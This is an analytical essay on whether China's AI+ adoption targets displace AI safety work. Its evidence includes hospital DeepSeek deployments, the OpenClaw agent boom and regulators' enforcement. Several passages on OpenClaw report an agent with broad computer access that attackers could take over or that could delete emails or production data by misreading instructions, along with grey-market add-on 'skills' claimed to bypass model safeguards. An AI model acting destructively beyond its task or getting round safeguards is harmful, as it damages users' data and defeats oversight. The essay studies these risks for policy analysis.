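Suppose a city with an adoption target introduces 100 AI systems and tests 20 of them. If it would have introduced 30 and tested 25 without the target, the target has crowded out five tests. If it would have tested only 15 of those 30, the target has crowded out none, but the city now has 80 untested systems instead of 15, so its residents may well be worse off. An increase in accidents therefore doesn't prove that the target crowded out testing.

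Three other situations can look the same from outside:

- Rules that were weak from the start. A hospital's internal model needs no CAC filing, and dropping the adoption targets would not change this, because the exemption is older than the targets.
- Rules that lag a new technology. TC260's incident guide suits chatbots better than agents. Rapid adoption makes the delay more costly, but the remedy is to update the guide.
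- A deliberate choice to accept more risk. Regulators relaxed their draft rule on parental consent for older teenagers who use companion apps. One can disagree with this decision, but nobody overlooked the question.

Deliberate choices are the hardest to distinguish from crowding out, because adoption pressure may have influenced the people who made them. The NDRC co-issued the rules on companion apps, but outsiders cannot see what it argued for. If the CAC would have kept its stricter draft without pressure to promote these apps, the change would count as crowding out, even though officials made it openly.

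The argument that AI+ crowds out safety depends on three premises: officials and companies gain from adoption, safety work takes resources and superiors rarely measure it, and adoption takes priority when the two conflict. The documentary evidence is good for the first premise, mixed for the second, and thin for the third.

### Officials and companies gain from adoption

Local leaders have career reasons to promote AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, lists four measures of regional leaders' performance: job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A new AI company can help with jobs, revenue and innovation, while careful testing of a government chatbot can help only with stability, by preventing a scandal.

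Cities have added their own numerical goals. Dongguan's government wants at least 800 AI-related companies, 300 benchmark applications and an industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2028. Chongqing's government wants the core industries of its intelligent economy to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030. According to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), the provinces' five-year plans mention AI more than 1,400 times, or about 45 times each. Word counts are weak evidence of effort, but these show that provincial governments know AI is a priority.

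Nanyang, a city in Henan, shows how such goals reach individual departments. Its officials drew up a ledger of 22 AI+ tasks, each with a deadline and a responsible body. By the end of 2027, for example, the health authorities are to bring AI-assisted diagnosis into large-scale use in local Chinese medicine, and the police are to make deeper use of a large model to assess threats and investigate cases. None of the tasks concerns the safety of these systems. The ledger is an undated annex, possibly a draft, and the plan it accompanies may well cover safety. But an official following the ledger can mark the diagnosis task as complete even if nobody has checked the tool's advice.

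Chongqing's action plan of December 2025 does better, because it makes the Party's cyberspace office and the city's big data bureau responsible for safety and calls for a platform to test large models and agents. But this item has no numerical target or deadline, at least in the abridged text that the city published. Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, issued a plan in May 2026 with much the same wording on safety but no testing platform. Its officials tailored the passages on industry to local rare earth and steel plants, so they seem to have thought harder about adoption than about safety. They also promised awards and subsidies, mainly for key technologies, demonstration projects and companies' digital upgrades.

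When Chongqing appraises state-owned companies, it now also counts their AI spending as profit if they record it as research. A manager who spends 10 million yuan on AI research would normally report 10 million yuan less profit, but the rule cancels out this loss in the appraisal. This is the clearest written reward in any of these plans. A company could presumably record research on testing its models in the same way, but the rule gives managers no reason to choose tests over a new application.

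The central government has put political pressure on its own companies. Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the commission that supervises central state-owned firms, told them at a February meeting on AI+ to "raise their political stance" (Ren, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, his deputy, Pang Xiaogang, had announced a dedicated AI strategy for these firms for 2026 to 2030 (Zhong, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*, 2026). When the commission reviewed the firms' work in 2025, it reported nearly 1,000 AI application scenarios in 16 industries (Liu, *2026年,中央企业将更好催生新质生产力*, 2025). These sources don't show that managers' pay depends on the number of scenarios, but managers can see that the commission reports that number.

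Private companies get subsidies. A month before the State Council published its plan, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission offered vouchers worth 600 million yuan for computing power, 300 million for the use of models and 100 million for training data. A company that pays another firm for a model can recover up to half the contract price, capped at 5 million yuan. Shanghai also covers up to half the cost of platforms for AI safety governance and testing, capped at 20 million yuan each, so its safety subsidies go mainly to specialist platforms. A company could perhaps use a computing voucher to test its own chatbot, but nobody requires it to.

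In draft measures of October 2025, Beijing's sub-centre, a new administrative area in the east of the capital, proposed rewarding compliance with up to 1 million yuan for a company that completes a generative AI filing and puts the service to good use. The city of Beijing also listed its number of filed models, the highest in the country, among its achievements for 2025, according to Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026). When officials treat filings as an economic success, they have a reason to help companies through the security assessment. They could help companies prepare better, or they could ask easier questions.

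The State Council's call for tolerance of trial and error also favours adoption. In the same item of the AI+ opinions, it asks for incentives to open up settings where companies can apply AI. Tolerance protects an official who approves a project that fails, but the opinions offer no similar protection to one who delays a project for more testing.

None of these incentives amounts to a formal national appraisal like the one China has for carbon emissions. In April 2026 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published rules for judging every provincial leadership on indicators such as total emissions and coal consumption. The NDRC carries out that appraisal under the guidance of the Party's personnel department. The AI+ opinions do not set up a similar appraisal, and the State Council does not appear to have added one since. The 70% and 90% targets also lack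 a denominator, so an official under pressure could choose a generous way of counting instead of rushing a risky system into use.

Party leaders also know that officials prefer visible results, and in early 2026 they began a study campaign on the "correct view" of political achievement. A commentary in People's Daily (2026) contrasts visible achievements, which are quick and easy to measure, with hidden groundwork that pays off later, and urges officials to do both. Safety testing is a good example of hidden groundwork, though the commentary is not about AI. The campaign may reduce the pressure somewhat, but the leaders' decision to start it suggests that the problem is not rare.

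### Safety work is costly, and superiors rarely measure it

Some tests need far more resources than others. The content tests for filing need fairly few. At two minutes per answer, a reviewer can mark the 1,000 answers in the human-judged test in about 33 hours. A hospital checking a diagnostic model needs confirmed diagnoses and many hours of doctors' time. A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen needs biologists, careful security and a lot of computing power.

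Many developers have little money for expensive safety tests. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, describe aggressive pricing and bundled credits that make it cheaper for start-ups and city governments to experiment. According to Graylin, text-based AI services earn little revenue inside China. Low prices help a county try a chatbot, but they leave the supplier less money for tests no customer has requested. Kong and Li add that uncertainty about the rules on guardrails raises costs for start-ups, and that ways of measuring safety when people work alongside machines are underdeveloped.

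Evidence about what developers do is scarce. Graylin and colleagues give the most direct account, based on conversations at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. They found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and already consider the existing rules burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Several people blamed American limits on chip exports, arguing that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. These people want Washington to relax the limits, so they had an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible that a laboratory with too few chips would reduce testing before training.

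The best evidence for or against crowding out would be figures on how many people a developer employs on safety, how much computing power they get, and whether either number fell after August 2025. Conversations cannot provide these figures. The CAC's filing notices and CAICT's mostly anonymous results are poor substitutes, and Concordia AI tests finished models from outside, so it cannot tell how much work a developer did before release. The voluntary precautions for GLM-5.3 and Kimi suggest that at least two developers do more than filing requires, but they do not show what those developers would have done without an adoption drive.

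Paul Triolo, another contributor to the conference notes, gives a more favourable account. He thinks China has assembled a network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that increasingly divide the work of evaluating advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's life and tests capability, safety and tool use in one process. But the laboratory has government support, so it is a poor guide to how a company in a price war behaves. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand early access to other developers' models.

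China does measure AI safety to some extent. Its national standard for generative AI has numerical pass marks, and in May 2026 the market regulator and the NDRC issued guidelines on developing AI measurement. The guidelines call for measurement standards for reliable, safe and trustworthy AI, and for research on specific quantities in 14 fields, such as the reliability of diagnostic algorithms. The NDRC's involvement is encouraging because it also coordinates adoption. However, the guidelines are a plan to develop measurements, and one of their premises is that existing methods measure AI inaccurately.

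Regulators measure the safety of some models, but there is little sign that superiors judge a mayor or factory director by the safety of the AI they introduce. Better ways to measure safety would not change this unless superiors used the results in appraisals.

### When adoption and safety conflict

China's leaders hold that development and security advance together. Huanqiu reports that in December 2025 the Central Economic Work Conference, which sets economic priorities for the coming year, called for expanding AI+ and improving AI governance in the same phrase. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft plan for 2026 to 2030 made AI+ a top national priority and called for a risk management system covering the full life cycle of AI, with safety monitoring and emergency response. Kristy Loke, who also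 contributed to the conference notes, thinks the record since 2023 supports the leaders' position, because regulators introduced rules early but kept many prohibitions narrow, and Chinese developers still produced models that compete with the best in the world.

This position is convincing where the buyer notices the fault. A factory will return a robot that keeps freezing, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to fix it. The position is less convincing where the harm falls on somebody else or takes years to appear. A hospital could be satisfied for a long time with a tool that saves its doctors an hour a day but misses one rare tumour.

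Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They added that detailed work on risks and countermeasures might be giving substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. Their judgement is well informed, but it came less than two months after the State Council published the AI+ opinions, and before regulators issued the agent guidelines or the companion rules. It also does not show that adoption targets crowd out safety work. A government can value development more than safety and still do as much safety work as it would have done without the targets, or it can knowingly accept more risk.

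Filing is one of several requirements that make it harder for adoption targets to crowd out safety. A local government cannot waive it, even if it wants a public chatbot launched. This is a strong objection to the crowding-out argument for public services, but not for internal systems that are exempt from filing.

Some customers insist on security too. Government departments should choose filed models for general uses, and banks have to protect their customers' records. Kong and Li list compliant products that run on the customer's own servers as a strength of Chinese suppliers, so suppliers can evidently make money from compliance. But much of what these customers buy is control over data. Running a model on its own servers lets a bank keep its records in-house, but it doesn't stop the model from giving bad advice.

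Officials also risk punishment after an incident, and their performance is judged partly on stability. This should make them careful about harms that are sudden and easy to trace, such as a government chatbot insulting a Party leader in a reply that users can screenshot and share. They probably have less reason to guard against harms their superiors might never discover, such as a chatbot giving slightly wrong pension advice to thousands of residents.

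### Which safety work is most exposed

Political content control is the biggest problem for the general argument. It costs companies money and delays launches, so if adoption pressure displaced every kind of safety work, content tests should have become easier or rarer. The filing system shows little sign of this, and Graylin found in July 2026 that regulators were still concentrating on information security and content.

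Adoption pressure may displace the safety work that no powerful body demands, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on internal uses, and leave political content control intact. This narrower version of the argument fits the evidence better. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the other columns.

| Safety work | Who insists on it | What happens if a company skips it | Exposure to adoption pressure |
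|---|---|---|---|
| Content tests for public services | The CAC | No filing, and so no lawful launch | Low |
| Protection of personal data | The CAC and the police | Fines, which can be large | Fairly low |
| Accuracy tests of a hospital's internal model | The hospital, and perhaps its ethics committee | Usually nothing until a patient comes to harm | High |
| Checks on a company's internal agents | The company itself | Usually nothing until an accident | High |
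| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Nobody by law | Nothing | High |

This pattern is consistent with Johnson's (2025) forecast in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the government will set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents, along with controls that reflect the Party's priorities for internal security. If that happens, content control would grow together with adoption, and other safety work would depend on whether leaders came to see it as a security matter.

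China's leaders may be starting to take AI safety seriously. Triolo calls Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety at the Shanghai conference groundbreaking, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". If the Party comes to see AI-assisted hacking or weapons design as a threat to the state, a powerful body will have a reason to insist on tests for dangerous capabilities.

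The refined argument is weakest on those tests. No Chinese rule required them before the AI+ opinions, and voluntary testing has grown since. Anyone who blames AI+ has to show that testing would have grown even faster without it. Chip shortages and price competition could also explain the shortage of tests, and both would exist without adoption targets. If rivals and customers are the main reason developers hurry, developers would behave much the same if the State Council dropped its targets.

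The argument is stronger for internal uses, because the State Council promotes them directly, supervisors count them, and a factory or office can shorten its own tests without asking anyone for permission.

Chongqing could help show whether the targets crowd out safety, because its deadline for the 70% target is a year before the national one. If they do, offices and state firms in Chongqing should have shortened their internal trials in 2026 by more than those in similar cities with later deadlines, while their content checks stayed the same. A researcher would need the start and end dates of trials from before and after the target was set, since Chongqing's offices may always have run longer or shorter trials than others.

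## What deployments and enforcement show

Whether adoption takes priority over safety when the two conflict depends on what officials and companies do, so official plans cannot show it. The penalties regulators have imposed provide some evidence, as do two rushes to install AI. Hospitals and local governments adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, before the State Council issued the AI+ opinions, and the agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, after their release.

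### DeepSeek in hospitals and government offices

DeepSeek released its low-cost open-weight models in January 2025 and allowed anyone to use and modify them commercially. A hospital could therefore run one on its own servers without paying for a licence.

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful count, based on a search of the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first deployment it found was on 10 February 2025, at a hospital affiliated with Sun Yat-sen University. A month later there were 37 deployments at 33 hospitals, and by late June there were 58 at 48.

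Counts that include other hospitals are less consistent. Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, put the number at nearly 90. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Integration Gives China's Health Care Stocks Shot in the Arm* (2025) reports that more than 100 top-tier public hospitals had experimented with the models by early March. Shen, in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*, gives a figure of at least 300 hospitals of all kinds. The totals depend on which hospitals are included and whether experiments count as deployments, but they all indicate a very fast start.

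Of the 58 hospital deployments of AI models that Jiang and colleagues found, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication. Hospitals said they had assessed the model beforehand in only 21 cases, gave results in 13, and named risks in five. None explained how it had tested the model. Only one hospital reported requiring a doctor to keep final responsibility.

The results that hospitals did publish look too good. They reported diagnostic accuracy of 90% to 100%, compared with roughly 62% to 93% in published studies. Hospitals may have tested the models on easier cases or announced only their successes, but the tasks also differed from those in the studies, so the gap does not directly measure exaggeration.

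A hospital that published nothing may still have run tests. Jiang and colleagues accept this, but they believe most hospitals skipped a comprehensive assessment, given how little time passed between the models' release and their deployment. This argument is fairly convincing for the hospitals that started in February and less so for those that started in May or June. Installing a model also doesn't mean doctors rely on it.

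In April 2025, within three months of the first deployment, clinicians warned in the medical journal JAMA that hospitals had moved "too fast, too soon". The team included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine. According to Shen, they worried that some doctors would trust false but plausible answers, while more cautious doctors would have to check the model's output under time pressure. They also pointed out that running a model privately makes each hospital responsible for its security, and that many hospitals lack the necessary defences.

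Wong later told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how a hospital should train, evaluate, test and monitor a model. Wong most feared that accidents would destroy trust and set medical AI back by years. On this view, careful testing helps adoption in the long run, even if it delays a launch.

The models can also prevent mistakes. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a doctor who was angry when a patient used DeepSeek to question a treatment. The doctor checked the medical guidebook and found that the advice had changed and the patient was right. A fair test would have to count the errors a model prevents as well as those it causes.

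There is less evidence about local governments. The same report mentions members of the public meeting "AI civil servants". Futian, a district of Shenzhen, launched a DeepSeek-based "digital employee" in 2025. In October, eight months after the first hospital deployment, the CAC and NDRC issued their guidelines for government offices, including the warning about "digital formalism". A national plan for hospitals followed in November, but it mainly promoted wider use of AI and left the standards until 2030.

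The AI+ targets cannot have caused this rush, because hospitals began it six months before the State Council set them. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the low cost of the models and to competitive pressure not to look technologically backward, which social media amplified. At most, the AI+ plan could have made an existing problem worse.

Officials could have known about the JAMA warning, which appeared about four months before the State Council called for AI-assisted diagnosis to spread in an "orderly" way. The State Council could have asked hospitals to test models on past cases first, but it did not.

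### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a better test of the AI+ plan because it spread after August 2025 and some local officials promoted it in the plan's name. The table shows the order of events in 2026.

| Date | Promotion and uptake | Warnings and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu already rent out servers for running OpenClaw | MIIT's vulnerability database warns of cyberattacks and data leaks |
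| 6 March | Tencent helps a large crowd in Shenzhen to set it up | |
| 7 March | Shenzhen's Longgang district publishes draft subsidies | |
| 7–8 March | Futian launches a government version | |
| 9 March | Wuxi's high-tech zone publishes draft subsidies with security conditions | |
| 10 March | Hefei's high-tech zone proposes up to 10 million yuan per project | CNCERT-CC calls the default security settings "extremely fragile" and warns about malicious add-ons |
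| 11 March | | Bloomberg reports limits at state agencies, state firms and banks |
| 13 March | | A centre under the Ministry of Public Security warns about exposed installations |
| 22 March | | CNCERT-CC and an industry association publish guidelines for users and companies |
| 17 April | | CNCERT-CC issues a further advisory |
| 9 June | | CNCERT-CC warns again about add-ons, known as "skills" |

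In a warning on 5 February, MIIT urged users to check permissions, close unnecessary public access and strengthen identity checks, according to CGTN (2026). Longgang's officials published their subsidies 30 days later, so they had time to take it into account.

Longgang District's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）* names the AI+ initiative among the policies it implements. The district offered to pay up to 40% of the cost of a company's OpenClaw system, capped at 2 million yuan a year, and to reward demonstration projects in fields including government and health care. None of the ten measures required applicants to secure the agent. The district did offer a 30% subsidy on storage devices with OpenClaw preinstalled, which sellers promote as a way to keep data on the user's own network. Keeping data there helps with privacy, but an agent on such a device could still delete the wrong files.

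Like Longgang, a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission used the AI+ label. In the week before the subsidies appeared, it held an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people as part of its "AI plus" strategy, according to Baptista in *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies, despite Beijing's security concerns*. This is the clearest link between the AI+ plan and the promotion of a product with known security problems.

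Within a week, six districts published draft packages with nearly identical tools, according to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026). Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* reports that Hefei's officials also planned to open health care, manufacturing and city services to agent testing.

But the packages differed on security, as a Xinhua round-up on Huanqiu shows. Wuxi's draft would require cloud platforms to give the agent only the permissions it needs, keep it out of sensitive folders and hold regular security drills. It would also require a certificate of compatibility with Chinese technology, so *anquan* here partly means self-reliance. Changshu's officials proposed supporting security certification for developers of add-on skills, at about the time CNCERT-CC was warning about malicious skills.

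These differences count against a simple argument that pressure to adopt AI crowds out security measures. Wuxi and Changshu were competing for the same start-ups under the same national targets, and their officials still included security measures. Adoption pressure may have made it easier for Longgang's officials to leave them out, but it did not force them to. All these texts were drafts, so they are evidence of what officials first thought to include, not of the conditions companies finally had to meet.

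### Limits in state bodies

Some central bodies and banks seem to have put security first. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, describes notices warning staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not use it even on personal phones connected to the office network. Others only needed prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

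Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026). The central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Despite that headline, the notices Bloomberg described were not a general ban.

Futian's government took a different course in the same week. Its "Government Lobster" agent, built on a local version of OpenClaw, reviews seven types of document when a business changes its health permit. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the agent gives staff an opinion within minutes, while the old preliminary review could take a working day. Staff use the opinion for reference, so a person still appears to make the decision.

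Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the company Futian hired, said the system was securely integrated into the government's external network. Xiao has an obvious interest in saying so, but a version that a district builds and manages may well be safer than one an employee downloads on their own. Futian's project therefore does not prove that its officials ignored the warnings.

Two analyses interpret the official response to OpenClaw differently. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* finds no unified central policy and suggests that the authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments while worrying about cybersecurity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* counts a "coordinated regulatory apparatus" among the strengths that OpenClaw revealed. The first account fits February and March better, when several agencies gave overlapping advice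 and districts offered money. The second is more plausible from May, when the CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on agents.

### What went wrong, and what nobody measured

CNCERT-CC's alert of 10 March about the AI agent OpenClaw concerned the product's design as well as careless users. Jiang (2026) reports in China Daily's *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* that the agent gets broad access to a computer so that it can work alone, which means an attacker who takes it over gains that access too. The agent could also misread an instruction and delete important emails or production data, according to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026).

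The available figures count exposed OpenClaw installations. A notice by Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, cites a security company's count of more than 135,000 installations that outsiders could detect on the public internet in February 2026. A later notice by Shanghai Jian Qiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, gives a figure of more than 340,000. Both figures are worldwide, and their methods may differ. Neither shows how many installations were broken into or how many were in China.

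The guidelines of 22 March advised individuals to run the agent on a separate device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). They also called on cloud companies to carry out security assessments. The guidelines came 15 days after Longgang's subsidies and more than six weeks after the first warning. By then, many people had installed the agent on their everyday laptops.

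In June, CNCERT-CC warned about a grey market in skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) describes packages that sellers claimed could bypass a model's safeguards or mine cryptocurrency, which China bans. CNCERT-CC told users to rely on official channels and grant as few permissions as possible. It had already warned about malicious add-ons in March, but the problem persisted.

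By October, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) referred to the "short-lived OpenClaw frenzy". The districts would probably have lost little by waiting a few weeks to add security conditions, although officials in March could not have known how long the enthusiasm would last.

Local officials, at least in Longgang, acted as if adoption came first, while banks and central agencies reportedly accepted slower adoption to protect their data. This fits the narrower argument that adoption pressure does the least damage where a powerful body insists on safety. But the safety warnings were mostly advice, while the districts were offering money for adoption.

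OpenClaw would probably have spread without the AI+ plan. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) points to cheap models and fierce competition among cloud companies, along with policy support. An investor told China Securities Journal that technology companies were keen to promote OpenClaw because agents make heavy use of their paid models. Tencent had a commercial reason to run its installation event, regardless of what the State Council wanted.

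### What regulators have punished

If adoption pressure had weakened enforcement in general, the CAC should have acted less often after August 2025. Its campaigns became larger instead.

| Action | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign from April 2025, first phase | Misuse of AI, including deepfakes | More than 3,500 product violations, 960,000 items and 3,700 accounts |
| Cases of February 2026 | AI content without labels | Several investigations of platforms |
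| ByteDance case, April 2026 | Missing labels in three products | Orders to correct, warnings, penalties for staff |
| Campaign from April 2026, first phase | Disinformation, harm to minors, low-grade content, unregistered models | More than 14,000 illegal products, 6 million posts and 26,000 accounts |

The 2025 figures come from *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from MLex (2026). The number of products rose about fourfold, but there were also more AI products to inspect, and the CAC may have counted them differently.

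These totals are hard to interpret. Eight days before the CAC announced them, Shanghai's regulator alone reported more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Either Shanghai accounted for most of the campaign or the two offices counted different things. Later in 2026, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) listed 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. That is fewer posts than in July, so these figures may cover only a later phase.

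The CAC has acted against a major company. On 28 April 2026 it announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (Reuters, 2026) confirms the action and notes that the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

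The labelling rules had been in force for almost eight months by then. ByteDance's importance to Chinese AI did not protect it from public criticism, which suggests that AI adoption does not always take priority over enforcement. The size of the penalties is not known, so it is unclear whether the company suffered more than some lost time and embarrassment.

Two days later the CAC began its four-month campaign. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distortion of classic literature and "digital swill" (muddled or vulgar AI content). The CAC planned to check registrations and providers' safety review mechanisms. By July it had removed nine open-source datasets, so the campaign reached some of the material that developers build on as well as finished apps.

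Enforcement totals can be large even when penalties are light. Across all internet enforcement in 2025, local CAC offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is roughly one fine for every eleven summonses, and many of these cases had nothing to do with AI.

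A few cases concern harms other than forbidden content, privacy or missing labels:

- In 2025, authorities in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains in a case about AI impersonation of the public figure Yu Donglai for marketing, according to OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025).
- In February 2026 the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition involving AI, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.
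- An earlier Merits & Tree digest lists China's first lawsuit over harm from a generative AI hallucination. This was a civil claim and not a penalty by a regulator.

The first two protect consumers and competitors from dishonest businesses. None of the three involves a hospital that used an untested model, a company whose agent damaged its own systems, or a developer that released a model with dangerous abilities. This is poor evidence of lenient enforcement, because regulators cannot punish a hospital for skipping a test that no binding rule requires, and the filing system does not cover most internal uses. Enforcement statistics can show crowding out only where there is a rule to enforce.

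### The state security minister's warning

Official attention to AI security has increased since mid-2026. In September, a day before TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework, the CAC's journal published an article by Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) summarises the six risks Chen described. Chen put the threat to political and ideological security first, and warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply.

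Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Such models could find weaknesses quickly and launch complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Chen did not accuse anyone of using these two against China. The other risks included espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, military uses, and algorithmic decisions in "social governance".

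The ministry had already published advice on OpenClaw in March, but a minister's article in the regulator's journal carries more political weight than advice to users. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) presents the article as part of a wider change. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told AFP that jumps in capability, prominent incidents and the automation of AI development had all made AI a higher priority for Beijing. A small team in California had also said that it used AI to build a program that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts.

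Regulators are now more likely to insist on tests for hacking ability, but this does less to protect hospital patients. A ministry worried about foreign attacks has good reason to protect a hospital's network but little reason to check whether the hospital's own model misses tumours. The mention of algorithmic decisions in social governance comes closest to addressing the risks of everyday government AI.

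Attention to safety grew while the adoption drive continued, so the two can increase together. Some people in industry treat faster progress as a condition for taking the risks seriously. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that American companies discuss. A developer who accepted this view would postpone safety work until the models were more dangerous.

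### Why the cases cannot settle causation

The State Council set the same targets for the whole country at the same time, so there is no region without the AI+ plan to use as a comparison. OpenClaw also spread abroad, and hospitals adopted DeepSeek before the targets existed, which suggests that cheap, popular software is enough to cause rapid adoption. Neither case shows how much safety work people would have done in 2026 without the plan.

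Reporting also favours cases of adoption. Journalists wrote about the districts that offered subsidies and the crowds that queued to install an agent. Six of China's thousands of districts and counties published packages within a week, while offices that decided to wait until the agent was safer got no coverage. Hospitals have reasons to announce a new system but few to announce that they cancelled one after a bad test. Enforcement figures are incomplete too, because the CAC reports how many products it removed but not how many it inspected. A rising total could therefore mean more violations, more inspections or both.

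Many of the most important cases go unrecognized or unreported. If a hospital's model contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the error may look like any other medical mistake. If a company's internal agent deletes records, the company can restore a backup and tell nobody. The lack of reported accidents is therefore only weak evidence that these systems are safe. Successful precautions are also hard to see, so good safety work could be missing from the record too.

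A researcher could get better evidence by applying Jiang and colleagues' questions to models that the same 100 hospitals introduced after August 2025. If the share reporting an assessment before launch fell well below 36%, crowding out would look more likely, while a rise would count against the argument. The researcher would still need to account for changes in what hospitals choose to publish, ideally by asking for the test records.
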